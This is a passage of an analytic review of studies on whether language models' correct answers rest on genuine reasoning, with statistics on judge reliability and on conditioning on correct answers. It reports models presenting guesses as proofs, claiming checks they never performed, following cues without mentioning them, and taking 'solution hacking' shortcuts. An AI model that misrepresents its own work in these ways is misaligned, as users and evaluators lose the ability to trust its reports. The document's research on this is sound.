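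About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. The share was similar for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people. The human figure is uncertain because the researchers could not classify the rules for another 19% of people's correct grids. If all of those rules were unintended, the human share would be about the same as o3's, but that is unlikely. Excluding the grids with unclassified rules, the human share is 9%.

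The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's own grid in over 90% of cases, but many different rules lead to the right grid, so a match on a right grid is weak evidence that the model used the rule it stated. A match is better evidence when the rule leads to an unusual wrong grid and the model produces that grid.

An unintended rule isn't necessarily bad. The digits were part of the models' input, and nobody has tested people on the same tables of digits. The practical problem with Gemini's rule is that it could fail if someone renumbered the colours, even though the puzzle would be the same.

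When the models worked from pictures, accuracy instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 got 29.2% of the grids right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles. For Gemini the figures were 5.8% and 23.5%. Many of these failures were plain errors by a model that had understood the puzzle, since the models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place.

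### Right outputs and wrong intermediate values

The function `largest` from the section on misleading names adds up a list. For [2, 5, 3], its running total is 2, then 7, then 10. If a model predicts the output 10 but says the total after the second number is 5, it may not have followed the loop. *CoRE* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests models for this kind of inconsistency. It uses 255 programs that solve 60 problems in different ways, and 243 questions, called probes, about values partway through a run.

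For the output scores in the table, a model gets credit for a problem only if it predicts every output correctly for every version of the program.

| | Outputs, direct | Probes, direct | Outputs, step by step | Probes, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 19.0% | 87.9% | 64.9% |
| o3 | 83.5% | 9.7% | 82.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 4.5 | 65.9% | 62.4% | 68.1% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.0% | 68.0% | 64.8% | 64.8% |

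Gao and colleagues call the gap in GPT-5's direct answers "superficial execution" and attribute it to reliance on surface patterns. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks because the probes were separate questions. The model may have computed a value when it predicted the output, even if it answered wrongly when asked about that value. The researchers also aimed the probes at the steps most likely to cause errors.

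Comparing the models raises further doubts about the probes. If the direct probe score measured how faithfully a model runs a program, DeepSeek-V3.2 would be far better at this than GPT-5 but much worse at predicting the result. GPT-5 may have handled the direct form of the probes badly. With step-by-step reasoning, seven of the eight models scored between 63% and 68% on the probes, although their strict output scores ranged from 34% to 88%. The narrow range of probe scores could mean that about a third of the probes are ambiguous or have faulty reference answers.

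Reading a model's explanation of its prediction is a more direct check. In *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) asked six small models to predict program outputs and explain their reasoning, which human experts then read. The reasoning was flawed in 12.8% of correct predictions by Qwen2.5-Coder, 49.7% of those by Mistral and 60.9% of those by Llama 3.2. Llama could retry for up to five rounds after being told its answer was wrong, so it may have found some outputs by elimination. Mistral had only one attempt at each program, so retries don't explain its result.

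### Science problems solved by guessing

*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) looked for shortcuts in 3,528 solutions that 11 models gave to hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. It uses the term *solution hacking* for a right answer in which a guess, a search or a remembered result replaces the step the problem is meant to test.

One problem asked which thallium salt is 81% metal by mass. The model recalled thallium sulphate, confirmed that it fits and stopped. It never worked out the figures for thallium carbonate (87%) or nitrate (77%), so it had not shown that sulphate was the only salt that fit. On a similar problem, a model first derived an equation from the data, then tried iron and used the equation to rule out the alternatives. Ren and colleagues count only the thallium solution as a hack, although both involved testing candidates.

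Another of their examples is more debatable. A problem asked which six consecutive primes multiply to a given 32-digit number. The model took the number's sixth root, about 200,162, and tried primes near that value until the product matched. The researchers call this a hack because it skips the number theory they expected. But every whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so a matching product proves the answer is right. The search is a hack only if the problem was meant to test a particular method.

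A panel of three judge models classed 2.2% of solutions as hacks on easy problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many subjects. These figures include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition of a hack requires a correct one. In the next table, the middle column covers only correct answers, and the last column gives the accuracy after removing hacks.

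| | Accuracy | Correct answers judged to be hacks | Accuracy without hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1% | 21.0% | 38.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9% | 11.0% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0% | 8.2% | 40.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0% | 23.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 44.1% | 5.7% |

GPT-5.5 has the highest accuracy of all 11 models but comes third once the hacks are removed.

The researchers also tried forbidding shortcuts. Their strictest prompt told three models to name a method before starting and to abstain if any key step was a guess. Accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models abstained on 22.5% of the problems. Ren and colleagues argue that models able to solve these problems properly would have replaced their hacks with real derivations, which mostly did not happen. However, correct solutions without hacks also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%, so about two fifths of the lost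 accuracy came from solutions that the panel had no objection to. With a milder prompt that allowed systematic search where a problem calls for it, accuracy fell only to 39.8%, and correct solutions without hacks stayed at about 35%.

### Proofs with a missing middle

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found a similar problem in solutions to the Putnam, a very difficult mathematics competition for university students. One question asks for which positive whole numbers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers a, b and c. The only answer is n = 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any n from 2 upwards, though its reasoning contains no such examination.

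The researchers used 215 problems, excluding those with easily guessed answers, such as yes or no. They kept only solutions with correct answers, and a model picked out the steps on which each argument depended. A judge model then looked for steps that were clearly invalid, helped the argument reach its answer and were never acknowledged as faulty. The researchers reviewed every flagged solution themselves and confirmed such a step in 13 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 69 correct solutions (19%), in 5 of 114 when it used extended thinking (4%), and in 2 of DeepSeek R1's 172 (1%).

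These solutions are misleading whatever produced the answer, because they present a guess as a proof. Arcuschin and colleagues also suggest that the strongest models are aware of their bad logic. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet examined its own solutions in a new conversation, it found a clearly illogical step in all 13 of the confirmed cases. But it also reported such a step in 40 of its other 56 correct solutions, so its answers about the 13 are weak evidence of what it recognised while writing them.

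The researchers had Claude attempt each of the 13 problems twice more to see whether the shortcuts were flukes. Seventeen of the 26 new solutions contained a shortcut, so some problems seem to lead to shortcuts. Only 5 of those 17 solutions reached the right answer, compared with 8 of the 9 without a shortcut. A study limited to correct answers would have missed the 12 solutions that used a shortcut and got the wrong answer.

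### How far to trust the judges

All these results except *CoRE*'s depend on someone's judgment of the reasoning. People agree fairly well on such judgments. When four people classified the same 192 grid-puzzle rules, pairs agreed 84.8% of the time on average. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. In the science study, only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often a second expert would have disagreed.

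The panel of judge models in that study matched the expert's label 75.4% of the time. This is a modest result, because labeling every solution clean would have matched 65% of the time. The panel missed 40 of the 103 hacks that experts identified and wrongly flagged 32 of the 190 clean solutions.

Ren and colleagues conclude from these errors that their hack rates are lower bounds, but that depends on how common hacks are. If a share h of the solutions are hacks, a panel with these error rates flags

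flagged = 0.61h + 0.17(1 − h)

which is more than h whenever h is below about 30%. If 10% of solutions were hacks, the panel would flag 21%.

In practice this is less clear, because the error rates vary. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so it can't have been wrongly flagging 17% of the clean ones there. The expert-labelled sample also contained extra solutions that an earlier judge had flagged, which would raise the apparent rate of false alarms. Correcting the earlier judge's figures for this raised the estimates for three strong models in every subject, including from 31% to about 37% in mathematics. The overall rates may well be too low, but an individual model's figure for correct answers isn't necessarily a lower bound.

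A difference in the judging rule also weakens the comparison between models. A solution normally counted as a hack if two of the three judges said so. Gemini 3.1 Pro was one of the judges and did not assess its own work, so its solutions counted as hacks only if both other judges agreed. Its 8.2% would probably have been higher under the rule that applied to GPT-5.5.

Judge models have particular trouble with work that looks rigorous. In one solution, a model claimed to have checked exhaustively that a number was prime. The judge accepted this, but the expert calculated that it was 23² × 1867. Looking for faulty steps can also miss shortcuts, because a guess followed by a correct check contains no faulty step. A step checker that Ren and colleagues tried flagged 53% of the clean correct solutions for small slips but passed 15% of the hacks.

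High agreement between two judges can also be weak evidence that they detect the same shortcuts. In the Putnam study, a newer judge model agreed with the original on 98.3% of steps, but most steps are unremarkable and easy to agree on. The newer judge flagged 26 of the 114 correct solutions that Claude had produced with extended thinking, whereas only 5 remained flagged after the original judge and manual review.

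### Scoring only the correct answers

Leaving out wrong answers, as Arcuschin and colleagues did, helps separate shortcuts from ordinary mistakes, but it also changes what the score measures. Pan and Pan worked out how much it changes, using arithmetic problems with several linked steps. Suppose a problem sets x = 4 + 3 and asks for 2x, which is 14. The tester then changes x to 10, and a model that works from x should now answer 20. Let C be 1 if the model answers the original problem correctly and 0 otherwise, and let A be 1 if it gives the correct new answer after the edit and 0 otherwise.

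The score on all the problems is the average of A, written E[A]. The score on correctly answered problems is the share with both A = 1 and C = 1, divided by the share with C = 1:

score on correct answers = E[AC] / P(C=1)

Subtracting E[A] gives the gap between the two scores. Because C is always 0 or 1, P(C=1) is the same as E[C], so

gap = E[AC]/P(C=1) − E[A] = (E[AC] − E[A]E[C]) / P(C=1) = Cov(A,C) / P(C=1)

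The last step uses the definition of covariance, which is positive when A and C tend to be 1 together. The result holds regardless of how the model works.

Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 problems correctly and responds properly to the edit in 48 of those. Of the 40 it gets wrong, it responds properly in 20. Its score is 48/60 = 80% on the problems it answered correctly and 68/100 = 68% on all problems. The covariance between answering correctly and responding properly is 0.48 − 0.68 × 0.60 = 0.072, and dividing by 0.60 gives 0.12, the 12-point gap between the two scores.

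The gap also equals the share of wrong answers times the difference between the two groups' scores, here 0.40 × (80% − 50%) = 12 points. It is zero if the model makes no mistakes, or if it responds to edits equally well whether or not its original answer was right.

The formula works for any yes-or-no label in place of A, and the gap can be negative. In the science study, the panel judged 38.2% of all of Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to be hacks, but only 23.7% of its correct ones. The 23.7% figure is the right one for deciding how much of the model's accuracy to discount, while 38.2% better describes how often it uses such methods.

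In Pan and Pan's largest experiment, GLM-5.3 answered 51.5% of 1,000 problems correctly. It responded properly to the edit in 50.7% of all cases and in 58.1% of those where its original answer was right, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). Three other models also had positive gaps, of 1.6, 2.4 and 6.0 points, though the intervals for the two smaller gaps included zero.

Difficulty accounts for part of it. Problems with fewer operations are easier both before and after the edit, so keeping only correct answers favours them. To measure this, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by number of operations, D, and split the covariance in two:

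Cov(A,C) = Cov(E[A|D], E[C|D]) + E[Cov(A,C|D)]

The first term comes from differences between the groups and the second from differences among problems within the same group. For GLM-5.3, differences between groups made up 42.8% of the gap, or about 3.1 of the 7.4 points. This share is descriptive, not causal, and it depends on how difficulty is measured. It was 26.6% when the measure was based on how far the edit moved the answer.

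The model received each edited problem as a new, separate task, so a failure after the edit does not necessarily mean that it had ignored its own steps. GLM-5.3 was right on 51.5% of the originals and 50.7% of the edited versions, about what a model that makes ordinary mistakes on half of such problems would score. The experiment's "faithfulness" score may therefore be mostly a second measure of accuracy.

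A shortcut could also create a gap, because a model that takes its answer from a cue can be right on the original problem and wrong once an edit makes the cue out of date. Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use in their main runs. But their detector relies on signs in the written reasoning, and the hint experiments showed that models can follow a cue without mentioning it. A further comparison on 291 problems with a planted cue does not depend on what the model wrote. Accuracy was 53.8% when the cue pointed to the right answer and 55.4% when it pointed to a wrong one, the opposite of what reliance on the cue would produce. However, only 83 of the problems had a wrong cue, so the comparison could have missed a difference of several points in the direction that reliance would produce.
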